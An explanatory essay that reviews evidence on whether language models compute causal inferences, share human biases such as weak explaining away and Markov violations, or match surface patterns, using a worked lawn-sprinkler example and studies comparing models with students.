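# Do language models reason causally or match patterns? The evidence, and what it means for trusting them under uncertainty

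## Causal inference and the three hypotheses about language models

Causal reasoning means drawing conclusions about cause and effect, such as whether a drug cured a patient or how doubling a shop's prices would affect its sales. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now answer such questions, including in legal and medical work, and researchers disagree about how they reach their answers. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) name three possibilities: normative causal computation, human-like shortcuts and brittle pattern matching.

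Suppose a lawn is wet in the morning, and either overnight rain or a sprinkler could have wet it. Learning that the sprinkler ran makes rain less likely than if the sprinkler had stayed off, because the sprinkler already accounts for the wet grass. A language model could reach this conclusion in three ways. It could work out what probability theory implies for two causes that share an effect. It could reason as people often do, using a simplified picture of the situation that gets the direction of the change right but its size wrong. Or it could repeat the usual answer without working anything out, because this is a classic teaching example of the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the model may have been trained on many retellings. A model that did this might fail when the same problem came in unfamiliar words.

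A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or a piece of one) given all the tokens before it. Dettki (2025), in *Reasoning Strategies and Robustness in Language Models*, gives the standard formulation, in which the probability of a whole text is the product of the predictions for its tokens, p(x1, …, xn) = ∏ p(xt | x1, …, xt−1), and training adjusts the model's parameters to minimise −∑ log p(xt | x1, …, xt−1). This penalty grows when the model gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next. Developers then usually train the model further on instructions paired with good responses, and on human ratings of its output. The basic objective includes no term for cause and effect. Training can favour computing with a causal model if that helps to predict text, but it can also favour a rough shortcut or a memorised phrase for the same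 reason. How the model is asked may also matter. Under direct prompting, it answers without writing out any reasoning first. In step-by-step reasoning, also called chain of thought, it first writes text that works towards the answer, either because the user asked for it or because developers trained the model to do so.

### Causal graphs and three kinds of causal question

A causal graph is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to their effects. The lawn's graph is Rain → Wet grass ← Sprinkler. The missing arrows matter as much as the drawn ones. Because the graph has no arrow between rain and sprinkler, and no variable pointing to both, anyone using it assumes that the sprinkler's timer runs independently of the weather.

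Suppose it rains on half of all nights and the timer independently runs on half. The grass is wet on 10% of mornings after a night with neither cause (from dew or a neighbour's hose), on 82% after a night with exactly one, and on 96.4% after a night with both. A thousand nights would then divide as follows.

| Night | Number of nights | Wet mornings |
|---|---|---|
| Neither rain nor sprinkler | 250 | 25 |
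| Rain only | 250 | 205 |
| Sprinkler only | 250 | 205 |
| Both | 250 | 241 |

Pearl's *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) sorts causal questions into three levels, a scheme that *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) still uses. Association concerns the probability of y given that we observe x, written P(y | x). Of the 676 wet mornings in the table, 446 followed rain, so seeing wet grass raises the probability of rain from 0.50 to 0.66.

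An intervention sets a variable from outside, and P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y when x is set this way, as opposed to observed. Suppose someone empties buckets of water over the lawn every evening. The grass is wet every morning, but the probability that it rained is still 0.50, because wetting the grass does not cause rain. In the graph, an intervention removes the arrows into the variable and leaves the other arrows unchanged.

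A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. For example, if the sprinkler ran last night, no rain fell, and the grass is wet, we can ask whether the grass would have been dry if the sprinkler had stayed off. Pearl writes the probability of a counterfactual as P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that y would have held under x, given that x′ and y′ in fact occurred. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026) contrasts the interventional question "What if I do?" with the counterfactual question "What if I had done?"

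Pearl's central claim about these levels is that information from a lower one cannot, by itself, answer questions at a higher one. A small change to the lawn shows why. The owner throws out the timer and works the sprinkler by hand, running it on 90% of dry nights and 10% of rainy ones. Records of a thousand such nights show wet grass on 83% of mornings after the sprinkler ran and on 75% of mornings after it did not. The sprinkler looks nearly useless. But forcing it on every night would give wet grass on 89% of mornings, and forcing it off would give 46%. The records mislead because the sprinkler runs mostly on nights when the rain is not there to help. Someone who knows the graph, and who has also recorded the rain, can recover the correct figures by averaging over the weather:

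P(wet | do(sprinkler)) = P(wet | sprinkler, rain) P(rain) + P(wet | sprinkler, no rain) P(no rain).

Without the graph, the reader couldn't know from the records alone to do this. Counterfactual questions also require more than experimental data. Nobody can re-run an experiment on patients who took a drug to see how the same patients would have fared without it, so answering the question for an individual patient requires a model of how the drug produces its effect.

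Pearl concluded in 2018 that the learning systems of the time, which fitted functions to observed data, could learn only associations. Language models complicate that conclusion because their training text includes reports of experiments and explicit statements of what causes what. A model can be right about an intervention because someone wrote down the result. Whether it does more than repeat such statements is a separate dispute.

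### Two causes of one effect

The lawn example is a collider, a causal graph in which two separate causes share one effect. Colliders have two properties that help tell reasoning processes apart.

The causes are independent when the effect is unknown. Before anyone looks at the grass, learning whether the timer ran leaves the probability of rain at 0.50. A Markov violation occurs when, despite this independence, information about one cause changes the judged probability of the other. Dettki and colleagues measure its size as |P(C1=1 | C2=1) − P(C1=1 | C2=0)|, where C1 and C2 are the causes, 1 means present and 0 means absent.

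Once the effect is known, its causes are no longer independent. Learning that one cause was present makes the other less likely, which is called explaining away. In *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence*, Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020) write that the probability of each cause rises when the effect is learned and falls again when another cause is found. Dettki and colleagues measure explaining away as P(C1=1 | E=1, C2=0) − P(C1=1 | E=1, C2=1), where E is the effect and C1 and C2 are its two possible causes.

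How large explaining away should be depends on how the causes combine. A common assumption is the leaky noisy-OR, a formula in which each present cause, and an unmentioned background, can independently produce the effect:

P(E=1 | C1, C2) = 1 − (1−b)(1−m1)^C1 (1−m2)^C2

Here m1 and m2 are the strengths of the two causes, and the background leak b is the probability that the effect occurs when neither stated cause is present. The effect fails to occur only if the background does not produce it, which has probability 1−b, and every present cause also fails to, each with probability 1−m. An absent cause has exponent 0, so its factor is 1.

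The lawn's percentages come from this formula with m1 = m2 = 0.8 and b = 0.1:

- with neither cause, 1 − 0.9 = 0.10;
- with one cause, 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.82;
- with both, 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.964.

Each cause has a prior probability of 0.5, so the priors cancel when one works backwards from wet grass to rain:

- if the sprinkler was off, P(rain) = 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.10) = 0.89;
- if the sprinkler ran, P(rain) = 0.964 / (0.964 + 0.82) = 0.54.

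The size of the explaining-away effect is therefore 0.35. The probability of rain stays above its starting value of 0.50 even when the sprinkler ran, because wet grass is still slight evidence for rain.

We can also use the formula to calculate the counterfactual if we read it as a mechanism in which the background and each cause succeed or fail independently. On a night with the sprinkler alone, the grass is wet with probability 0.82, and the background would have been enough with probability 0.10. Given that the grass was wet, the chance that it would have been wet without the sprinkler is therefore 0.10 / 0.82, or 0.12. For a new night with neither cause, the chance is 0.10. The counterfactual figure is slightly higher because wet grass makes it a little more likely that the dew was heavy that night.

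A question seldom states the background leak, b. Setting b to 0 is a closed-world reading, which assumes that nothing matters except what the question mentions. Wet grass with the sprinkler off then proves rain, and explaining away grows to 0.45. An open-world reading allows for other factors, and with b at 0.4 the same evidence gives rain a probability of only 0.69, while explaining away shrinks to 0.16. So a person or a model that shows weak explaining away may be making an error, or may be allowing for other causes of wet grass, such as dew. Markov violations are less ambiguous, because the formula governs the effect and leaves the causes independent, so no choice of b, m1 or m2 produces one.

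They can sometimes be excused, though, because a reasoner may suspect a link between the causes that the question left out. In 2016, *Discounting and Augmentation in Causal Conditional Reasoning* considered this defence for the sprinkler example: people do not water lawns in the rain, so it makes sense to treat rain and sprinkler use as negatively related. The defence is weaker for oversleeping and a car breakdown, which can each make someone late for work, because it is hard to see why either should make the other less likely.

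### What each hypothesis predicts

Normative causal computation means answering as probability theory and a stated causal model require. In the lawn example, the answers should be 0.89 and 0.54 when the question gives the numbers. When it does not, the answers should at least all fit one set of values for the strengths, leak and priors.

A human-like shortcut is a simplified way of judging causes that produces the systematic errors people make, which psychologists have documented well. *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure* (2024) lists Markov violations, failures to explain away and conservative inferences, which are judgments closer to the middle of the scale than the causal model allows. *A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning* (Rehder, 2025) defends one explanation of these errors, the mutation sampler, which Rehder developed with Davis. This model assumes that people imagine possible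 states of the situation one after another and judge probabilities by how often each kind of state turns up. With enough samples, the procedure converges on the normative answer. But people take only a few, perhaps a dozen, and they start from states that look typical on a superficial reading of the causal story. For the lawn, those states are "rain, sprinkler, wet" and "no rain, no sprinkler, dry", so these two turn up too often in the samples.

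We can roughly imitate the effect by keeping 800 of the thousand nights in their true proportions and replacing the other 200 with 100 nights on which everything happened and 100 on which nothing did. Before anyone looks at the grass, the sprinkler now appears to raise the probability of rain from 0.4 to 0.6, a Markov violation of 0.2. Explaining away falls from 0.35 to 0.25. This single sampling bias produces both errors, in the same directions as those seen in experiments with people. In the collider experiment that Rehder describes, people's explaining away was much weaker than the normative model predicted, even after he had fitted the model to their judgments, so a generous allowance for background causes does not fully explain the weakness.

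The mutation sampler also predicts when the errors should stop. Rehder told one group of people about a network in which one variable causes two others, which both cause a fourth, and each cause makes its effect more likely. These people committed the usual Markov violations. Others heard about the same network, except that in one of the four causal relations the cause made its effect less likely. No state of the variables is then consistent with all four relations, so sampling has no favoured starting point, and the violations disappeared. This suggests a demanding test for language models. If a model shares the human process, its errors should disappear under the same conditions, and that result would be much stronger evidence of a shared process than a similar average error rate.

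Brittle pattern matching means answering from learned regularities in wording or content, so that irrelevant changes alter the answer. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, contrast this with using a structured model of the world, and illustrate the difference with two prompts. In the first, Chicago is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the question is where Chicago is now. The second replaces Chicago with a painting. The correct answer to both is "north". A reasoner with the right model should find both equally easy, but a pattern matcher may find the painting harder, because cities are associated with compass directions and paintings with the inside of a room, where people think in terms of front and back.

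Applied to colliders, the three hypotheses make these predictions.

| | Normative causal computation | Human-like shortcut | Brittle pattern matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining away | Present, with a size that follows from strengths, leak and priors | Present but too weak | Strong in familiar examples, erratic elsewhere |
| Markov violations | None when the causes are independent | One cause raises the judged probability of the other | Either direction, depending on what usually appears together in text |
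| Renamed variables | Same answers if the question states the probabilities | Much the same errors, since the causal story is unchanged | Answers change |
| Irrelevant text | Same answers | Possibly larger errors, if reading it uses up limited capacity | Answers change, especially if the text contains a familiar cue |
| Unmentioned causes | Any background leak, used consistently | Some room for outside factors | Whatever the topic usually brings up |

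Unmentioned causes separate the hypotheses least, because probability theory does not determine the value of b. Renaming separates them best, provided the problem supplies the probabilities, as the problems in *Caliper* do. *Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) replaces names such as "smoking" and "cancer" with placeholders and leaves the causal graph, the probabilities and the question unchanged. Anything that reasons only from those three must give the same answer before and after. If a question does not specify the strength of a cause, the word "smoking" carries information about it, and a model could reasonably change its answer after renaming.

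### Why the hypotheses are hard to separate

Any of the three processes can produce correct answers. Yu and Zhou point out that each question on a standard test combines a causal structure with everyday wording, so a high score fits real inference and learned word associations equally well. Zhao and colleagues also object that many tests are multiple-choice, which may let models rely on superficial cues, and that scoring only the final answer hides why a model fails.

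A model also does not have to use the same process throughout. It might compute when the problem gives numbers and fall back on familiar phrases when it does not, or behave differently when it has room to write out its reasoning. Zhao and colleagues report that models with high accuracy on short two-option causal questions did far worse when they had to grade the strength of several causes in a long text. The models could have switched processes, or they could equally have used the same process on a harder task. Accuracy figures cannot distinguish between these explanations.

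Errors don't settle the question either. People who can state exactly what makes a number even sometimes take 798 for odd, which Studdiford and Lupyan use to show that having a rule is different from applying it reliably. An inconsistent model may therefore understand a problem abstractly without always showing it. Conversely, machinery that is sensitive to content could produce answers that look perfectly abstract. Shortcuts and pattern matching are also less distinct than the table suggests. Studdiford and Lupyan argue that people's everyday causal reasoning is itself largely pattern matching, in which case sensitivity to content would make a model more like a person.

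A good fit between a formula and a model's answers also doesn't show how the model produces them. Dettki counts reasoning as normative when some setting of a causal model's parameters closely fits the judgments. This is a sensible standard for behaviour, and it allows very different systems to be compared. But a system that had only memorised 0.89 and 0.54 would fit the noisy-OR exactly. A stricter test is to predict judgments that were not used in the fitting. Success shows that the answers are consistent with one another, but not how they arise. To learn that, researchers have to look inside the network, and preferably change something there and observe the effect on the output.

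### Intrinsic uncertainty

Dettki and colleagues warn that strictly following stated causal rules may fail where uncertainty is intrinsic, meaning that it remains however well one reasons from the available facts. In the lawn example, the probability of rain is 0.54 when the grass is wet and the sprinkler ran. Answering "it rained" or "it did not rain" with full confidence is therefore a mistake, even if the answer turns out to be right.

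Two kinds of ignorance resemble this but are resolved differently. A person who has all the lawn's numbers but has not yet done the sum may be unsure whether the answer is 0.54 or 0.64. Arithmetic would settle the question, and more evidence about the weather would not help. *Logical Induction* (2016) treats this as uncertainty about a logical fact, namely what a known computation will output, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs. Step-by-step reasoning can in principle remove this uncertainty, but it cannot change the 0.54 itself.

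The other kind is ignorance of facts that someone could look up. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin toss with the question whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who speaks no Swahili may give each answer even odds in both cases, but can settle the question about the word with a dictionary. Specialists call uncertainty about the coin aleatoric and uncertainty about the word epistemic, and usually explain the terms as irreducible and reducible.

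That explanation leaves out which resources may be used to reduce the uncertainty. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves the point with a small example. A hidden bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. All the training data come from a region where outcomes are fair coin flips unrelated to the bit, but the question is about another region, where the outcome equals the bit. A single observation from the second region would reveal the answer, while even a million more from the first would not help. Similarly, in the lawn example, checking a rain gauge would show what happened last night, while records of other nights can only sharpen the estimate of 0.54. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) concludes that a claim about reducible uncertainty has to name the resource that would reduce it. Intrinsic uncertainty is therefore relative to the available facts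 and does not require the world to be fundamentally random.

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, observe that an ambiguous request looks irreducibly uncertain to a system that must answer at once, but the uncertainty becomes reducible if the system can ask what the user meant. A model with access to the neighbour could ask about the gauge. A model may also be unsure whether the question names the right variables. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) classes this as ontological uncertainty, separate from uncertainty about quantities inside the frame. An unmentioned garden hose is an example. The background leak assigns such possibilities a combined probability without identifying them.

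A single stated probability does not reveal which kind of uncertainty lies behind it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that heads has probability one half both for a coin known to be fair and for a coin whose bias could be anything, with every value equally likely. A model that answers "50%" for both is therefore correct, and its answers should differ only once it has further evidence. After eight heads in ten tosses, it should still answer 50% for the fair coin but 75% for the other.

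## The same causal judgments from people and from models

Telling the three hypotheses apart requires asking people and models the same questions. The human answers about colliders in the studies below all come from one experiment, which Rehder and Waldmann published in *Failures of explaining away and screening off* (2017). They compared people who read a description of a causal system with people who saw data from it. The comparisons with language models use one group of 48 New York University undergraduates, who read a description and saw no data.

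### Eleven questions without a correct number

The stories came from sociology, economics and meteorology, and each had two causes of one effect. In the sociology story, high urbanization causes high socio-economic mobility because big cities offer many opportunities. Low interest in religion also causes it, because people without religious restraint accumulate wealth. The researchers chose topics that undergraduates knew little about, so the students would reason from the causal relations they had just learned. For the same reason, they taught some students that high urbanization causes *low* mobility. Neither the story nor the direction had a significant effect on the answers.

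After a test on this material, the students answered 11 kinds of question by moving a slider between 0 and 100, with a diagram of the graph still on the screen. The lawn example from the previous section shows the questions and the answers that someone who knew all the numbers would give.

| Kind of question | Lawn version | Correct answers for the lawn |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the effect | How likely is wet grass after neither cause, one cause, or both? | 0.10, 0.82, 0.96 |
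| Independence of the causes | Nobody has seen the grass. How likely is rain if the sprinkler ran, or if it stayed off? | 0.50, 0.50 |
| Finding the cause of a known effect | The grass is wet. How likely is rain if the sprinkler ran, if we know nothing about it, or if it stayed off? | 0.54, 0.66, 0.89 |
| Finding a cause when the effect is absent | The grass is dry. How likely is rain in the same three cases? | 0.17, 0.17, 0.17 |

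The answers for dry grass are equal because, under the noisy-OR, dry grass means that the background and every present cause independently failed to wet the grass. Once we know the grass is dry, learning about the sprinkler doesn't change the probability of rain.

Nobody told the students how common high urbanization is, how reliably it raises mobility, or how often mobility is high without either cause, so none of the 11 questions has a single correct answer. The students had to rely on their own assumptions, which their answers reveal. For example, someone who puts the likelihood of the effect at 30 when both causes are absent is allowing for causes that the story left out. If the problem had supplied every number, it would have tested whether they could do the calculation. People need no training in statistics to take part. The test can still show that answers are inconsistent with each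 other, but not whose probabilities are closer to the truth.

The students understood the basic setup, since they rated the effect as more likely when more causes were present. But they also rated one cause as more likely when the other was present, a tendency that Rehder and Waldmann call the rich-get-richer principle. They explained away only weakly, scoring 0.099 in Dettki's thesis on the scale from the previous section, where the lawn example scores 0.35.

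*Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025), a workshop paper from December, gives 0.09 for the same quantity. Some text copies also show a human score of −0.00 in the same sentence. This must be an error, probably from file conversion, because the paper counts 27 entries with scores above zero but only 24 above the human score. The two counts would match if people scored zero.

### Four models and two versions of the result

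Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, gave the same questions the students had answered to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Claude 3 Opus from Anthropic and a Gemini Pro model from Google. Each prompt contained a whole story and one question, which the model had to answer with a single number. All four models judged the effect more likely when more causes were present. The preprint and the conference proceedings paper both report this basic result, but their other findings conflict.

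| | Preprint | Proceedings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's rank correlation with people | 0.37, the lowest of the four | 0.76, the highest of the four |
| Explaining away | GPT-4o most, then Claude; reversed in Gemini and GPT-3.5 | Gemini most clearly, GPT-4o weakly; reversed in Claude and GPT-3.5 |
| Larger Markov violations than people | GPT-3.5 and Gemini | GPT-3.5 |
| Models that the mutation sampler fits better than a plain causal model | All except GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 only |
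| Imagined states in the fitted sampler | About 4 for people, 2 to 5 for models | About 4 for people, 26 to 44 for models |

Part of the disagreement comes from a change of definition. In the proceedings, Dettki and colleagues split explaining away into two effects. Explaining away proper is the fall in one cause's probability when the other cause turns out to be present (from 0.66 to 0.54 in the lawn example). Augmentation is the rise when the other cause turns out to be absent (from 0.66 to 0.89). Claude and GPT-4o showed strong augmentation, Gemini showed almost none, and no model fully satisfied both conditions. A single score covering the whole range between the two cases hides this difference.

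The definition does not explain why Gemini's result differs between the two versions. In the preprint, learning that one cause was present made Gemini rate the other as *more* likely, but in the proceedings it made Gemini rate the other as less likely. The human data are the same in both versions, so Gemini's answers must have changed, though neither version explains why. The proceedings specify Gemini 1.5 Pro, while the preprint says only "Gemini-Pro". The preprint's sample prompt also describes an absent cause as "low urbanization", while the proceedings use "normal urbanization". "Low" could suggest an opposing force, whereas "normal" suggests nothing unusual. But the wording may not fully explain the change, because the thesis also has a sample prompt with "low" and ranks Gemini 1.5 Pro above people on explaining away.

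The last two rows of the table are the most relevant to whether models share the human shortcut, because they come from fitting the mutation sampler, a theory of how people reason. The sampler produces human errors when it samples only a few states. The preprint's results suggest that three of the four models share this process, and Dettki and colleagues concluded there that the same associative bias often sways language models. However, the results in the proceedings suggest that the better models do not share it. If changing "low" to "normal" was enough to cause this difference, that would itself be evidence of brittleness.

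### More than twenty models under eight conditions

In the 2026 study, Dettki and colleagues extended the comparison to more than 20 models from the same three companies. The study, which also appears as *Are LLMs Biased Like Humans?*, shares its design and human baseline with the thesis and the December workshop paper, so these publications count as one body of evidence. The models in the thesis came out between March 2023 and August 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

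The researchers varied three features of the prompt, which gives eight combinations:

- **Names.** The variables kept their meaningful names or received random ten-character strings such as "u8jzPde0Ig".
- **Irrelevant text.** The prompt was either clean or overloaded. An overloaded prompt had extra sentences after the explanation of each causal relation, taken from one of the other stories or from "lorem ipsum", the Latin-like filler that designers use.
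- **Reasoning.** The model gave a number at once (direct prompting) or had to think step by step first.

The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, to zero for every model that supported it. Human answers exist for only one of the eight combinations, the one with meaningful names, clean text and a direct answer.

The researchers calculated explaining away and Markov violations directly from the answers, using the formulas in the previous section. The thesis counts Markov violations of up to 0.05 as none. Its text also gives a narrower formula for explaining away, which starts from the case where nothing is known about the other cause instead of the case where that cause is absent. The lawn example would score 0.12 on this formula instead of 0.35. The axis of the thesis's chart uses the wider formula, as does the 2026 study, so the human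 score of about 0.1 should be read on the wider scale.

The rest of the analysis depends on fitting the leaky noisy-OR to each model's answers in each condition. The researchers searched for the background leak, causal strengths and prior probability that bring the formula closest to those answers. Both causes share one prior. The fit has three adjustable numbers if the causes also share one strength, and four if each has its own.

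The rating of the effect's likelihood with neither cause present indicates the leak, the rating with one cause present indicates the strength, and the answers to the two independence questions indicate the prior. These numbers then determine all the other answers. Rule fidelity is the mean strength minus the leak. The 2026 study calls it background-adjusted causal strength, and the thesis calls it leak-adjusted determinacy. For the lawn, it is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. A value of 1 means that a present cause always produces the effect and that nothing else ever does.

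Because a flexible formula can fit almost anything, the researchers also tested it on answers it had not seen. They fitted it to ten of the 11 kinds of question, predicted the remaining one, repeated this for each kind and pooled the predictions. The score is R², the share of the variation in the answers that the predictions account for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean answer).

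Perfect predictions score 1, and always guessing the mean scores 0.

### Models explain away more and allow for less

Most models explained away much more than the students did. In Dettki's workshop paper, 27 of 30 entries showed some explaining away, and 24 showed more than people did. The entries cover fewer than 30 models, because in the matching list in the thesis, one entry is the students and 11 others are three GPT-5 models at different settings of reasoning effort.

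Most models also treated the causes as independent, with scores close to zero. Eight entries showed Markov violations under direct prompting. The largest violations exceeded the students' and came mostly from small or old models such as Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. Unusually, GPT-4.1 mini ranks near the top for explaining away but also has a larger Markov violation than people do. The mutation sampler produces both human errors from a single bias, so a model that makes only one of them probably doesn't reason the way people do, even if that error is large.

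The students scored about 0.45 on rule fidelity, and most models scored higher, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash close to 1. A few models scored below the students, some even below zero, which means they expected the effect to occur often without either cause and gave little weight to the causes. The models that explained away strongly and kept the causes independent had fitted leaks between 0 and 0.1 and strengths between 0.75 and 0.99. The models with Markov violations or weak explaining away had leaks between 0.15 and 0.62 and strengths between 0.25 and 0.82.

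A model will beat people on both rule fidelity and explaining away if it assumes the story is complete, meaning that causes never fail and nothing else produces the effect. Under that assumption, if the effect occurs without one cause, the other must be present. If the effect occurs with one cause present, the other keeps its prior probability, so explaining away is 0.5 when the priors are even. Whether the assumption is a mistake is a separate question, and Dettki and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts don't specify whether to consider unmentioned causes.

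Allowing for other causes doesn't fully explain why people explain away weakly, either. If the two causes are equally strong and each has a 50% chance of being present, every combination of strength and leak with a rule fidelity of 0.45 gives explaining away of more than 0.14. The students showed only 0.1, so some of the weakness probably comes from the same associative habit as their Markov violations.

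Another possible reason for the gap is that people answered on a slider that started at 50, while the models typed a number. The proceedings paper suggests that this may have kept people near the middle of the scale. People's highest and lowest average ratings in that study were 66 points apart, compared with 95 for GPT-4o. If the slider pulled every answer a third of the way towards 50, the lawn's explaining away would fall from 0.35 to 0.23, and its rule fidelity, calculated from the answers for no cause and one cause, would fall from 0.7 to about 0.4, without any change in reasoning. But this pull cannot create a Markov violation, because two equal answers stay equal. The difference in Markov violations is therefore the most trustworthy of the three differences between people and models.

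The study's rank correlations make models look more human than these results suggest. Under direct prompting, the best models' answers had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the students'. But most of that agreement comes from the broad order of the answers, from likely to unlikely. Anyone who rates an effect as likely when its causes are present, and a cause as unlikely when its effect is absent, will produce much the same order, with or without the human biases.

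### Renaming, irrelevant text and step-by-step reasoning

Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgments barely changed across the eight conditions, whether the causes were interest rates or random strings and whether or not the prompt contained filler. In all of them, it showed high rule fidelity, strong explaining away, and near-zero Markov violations. The noisy-OR model predicted its held-out answers with an R² of up to 0.99.

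Other models varied more, and irrelevant text affected their answers more than renaming did. Dettki found that random names did not reduce the consistency of most models' answers. Extra sentences made the answers harder to fit with one set of parameters, particularly when the names were random too. With the extra text, many models also explained away less, and Markov violations became more common, though they remained smaller than the students'. Brittle pattern matching most directly predicts that answers would get worse when familiar terms such as "urbanization" or "interest rates" were removed, but for most models they did not. The results may differ in everyday scenarios, where the words carry stronger associations.

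For each model, the researchers compared the overall spread of answers between the sociology, economics and meteorology stories and found no significant difference. This is a weak test, because a model could answer the same question quite differently in two stories and still have the same overall spread in both. In the preprint of the four-model study, the fitted strengths of the two causes differed by at least 0.45 on average for the models, compared with 0.12 for people, and the researchers took this as a sign that the models were using their knowledge of the subjects. In the proceedings version, the models relied on such knowledge no more than people did.

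Step-by-step reasoning helped the weakest models most. Under direct prompting with clean, meaningful stories, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had a held-out R² of 0.277 and a rank correlation of 0.34 with people, and it showed no explaining away. When it reasoned step by step, the correlation rose to 0.845, level with the best models, and explaining away appeared. Across all models, the median R² rose only from 0.933 to 0.941, but the lowest R² rose to 0.692. The gains were larger with overloaded prompts, where explaining away largely returned to its level with clean prompts.

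Reasoning did not help every model. Models that already explained away strongly, such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, did so slightly less after reasoning, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's Markov violations got worse. Rule fidelity also fell slightly in some of the models where it had been highest, including Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The thesis includes GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in its family, at four settings of reasoning effort. At the minimal setting and under direct prompting, it ranks last for rule fidelity and second to last for explaining away. At the three higher settings, it ranks above people on both. The network is the same each time, so even a single model may use different processes for the same kind of problem, depending on how much it writes or works through before it gives a number.

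### A human bias in chains

The finding that models mostly lack human biases applies to colliders, and an older experiment on a different task had the opposite result. In *Biased Causal Strength Judgments in Humans and Large Language Models* (2024), Keshmirian and colleagues asked people and models how strongly one variable causes another, and changed only the graph around the pair. According to Dettki and colleagues' summary, people rated the link from C to B as strongest in a chain, A → C → B. They gave lower ratings when C was a common cause of A and B, A ← C → B, and when the link stood alone.

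In the lawn example, this is like judging that rain wets the grass more effectively when the story also mentions the clouds that brought it. The link from rain to wet grass has a strength of 0.8 in all of these graphs, because that strength describes what rain does once it falls. The rain's causes and its other effects should not change it.

Language models showed the same pattern as people, but only at a sufficiently high temperature, which complicates the comparison with colliders. At temperature zero, a model chooses the most likely next token each time, so its reply barely changes between runs. At higher temperatures, less likely answers also appear, and the average can shift. The preprint of the four-model study mentions runs at five temperatures but reports only the results at zero, and the larger study also used zero wherever it could. A bias that shows up only in the spread of a model's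 answers would not appear in those results. Models may also share human biases about how strong a cause is but not about which cause was present, since these are different judgments.

### From answers to process

Dettki's thesis concludes that the Pro and Flash versions of Gemini 2.5 compute with a causal model on these tasks instead of matching surface patterns. It cites the noisy-OR's good fit, which is stable under renaming and resistant to irrelevant text. These results are evidence about the models' behaviour, but it is less certain how much they reveal about the process behind it.

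A high R² for the formula's fit cannot separate normative computation from the human shortcut, so we also need the separate scores for explaining away and Markov violations. The formula can fail, because it has only three or four adjustable numbers to account for 11 average answers, and it did fail for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite under direct prompting. But the students scored 0.937 on the held-out test even though they violated independence and hardly explained away. The lawn example shows how this can happen. The previous section imitated the mutation sampler by mixing extra "everything happened" and "nothing happened" nights into the sample, which produced a Markov violation of 0.2. The original lawn formula still predicts the 11 answers from that distorted sample with an R² of about 0.97, because most of the variation is between questions with obviously high answers and questions with obviously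 low ones, and the biases affect only a small part of it.

Nor can it separate computation from a few verbal rules. Consider a reasoner who never calculates anything and follows four rules:

- with no cause, there is no effect, and with no effect, there was no cause;
- with any cause, the effect happens;
- if the effect happened and one cause was absent, it was the other one;
- in every other case, say 50.

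With even priors and a rule fidelity of 1, these rules give the correct answer to 10 of the 11 questions. The exception is the probability of a cause when the effect is present and nothing is known about the other cause, where the correct answer is 67. The rule-follower's answers have an R² of about 0.98 against the correct ones. So the models with the highest rule fidelity, which look the most normative on every measure in the study, are also the ones whose answers require the least probability theory. This doesn't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best-performing model, follows such rules, but the test is least able to detect them in that model.

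Problems with intermediate strengths would be more revealing, because no simple rule produces 0.54 and 0.89. Other graphs would also help. All of these experiments use a collider in which both causes make the effect more likely, and none includes the test with one preventive relation that Rehder ran on people. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 would be natural candidates for that test, because they make errors that could disappear in it.

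The comparison with people is limited because no students saw the random names or the overloaded prompts. People might handle filler text as badly as small models do, so the weakness may not be specific to machines. Dettki suggests testing people, partly because the results would show where models could usefully support human judgment.

Only models have answered the renamed questions, and the lack of human answers is a bigger problem than it seems because the original stories may suggest that the causes are related. Participants and models learned that each cause can bring about the effect independently, which strictly describes how the causes act, not whether they occur independently of each other. In one version of the economics story, low interest rates raise retirement savings by stimulating growth, and small trade deficits raise them because people have money left over "when the economy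 is good". A student could reasonably suspect that a good economy causes both, and a Markov violation would then be sensible. The reversed versions of the stories and the lack of any difference between them count against this as a full explanation. Asking people the questions with random names would settle the matter, since nobody has beliefs about how "u8jzPde0Ig" and "xLd6GncfBA" go together.

Finally, the models' training data may have included this kind of test. Psychologists have used it since at least 2003, Rehder and Waldmann's results were published in 2017, and explaining away is a standard topic in probability textbooks. The training data could therefore contain both the correct pattern and the warning that people get it wrong. Random names rule out recall of facts about urbanization, but the problem keeps the same structure: two causes, one effect, a sentence saying that each cause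 can produce the effect independently, and a question about one of them. A model that had learned how such problems usually turn out could recognise that structure whatever the names were, and answer accordingly. Dettki also notes that developers may have trained some models on problems with nonsense variables, and that the companies do not disclose enough to check. For the same reason, the thesis proposes using a model whose internal workings are open to inspection, and comparing its activity on these questions with and without step-by-step reasoning.

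## Recalling causal statements from text

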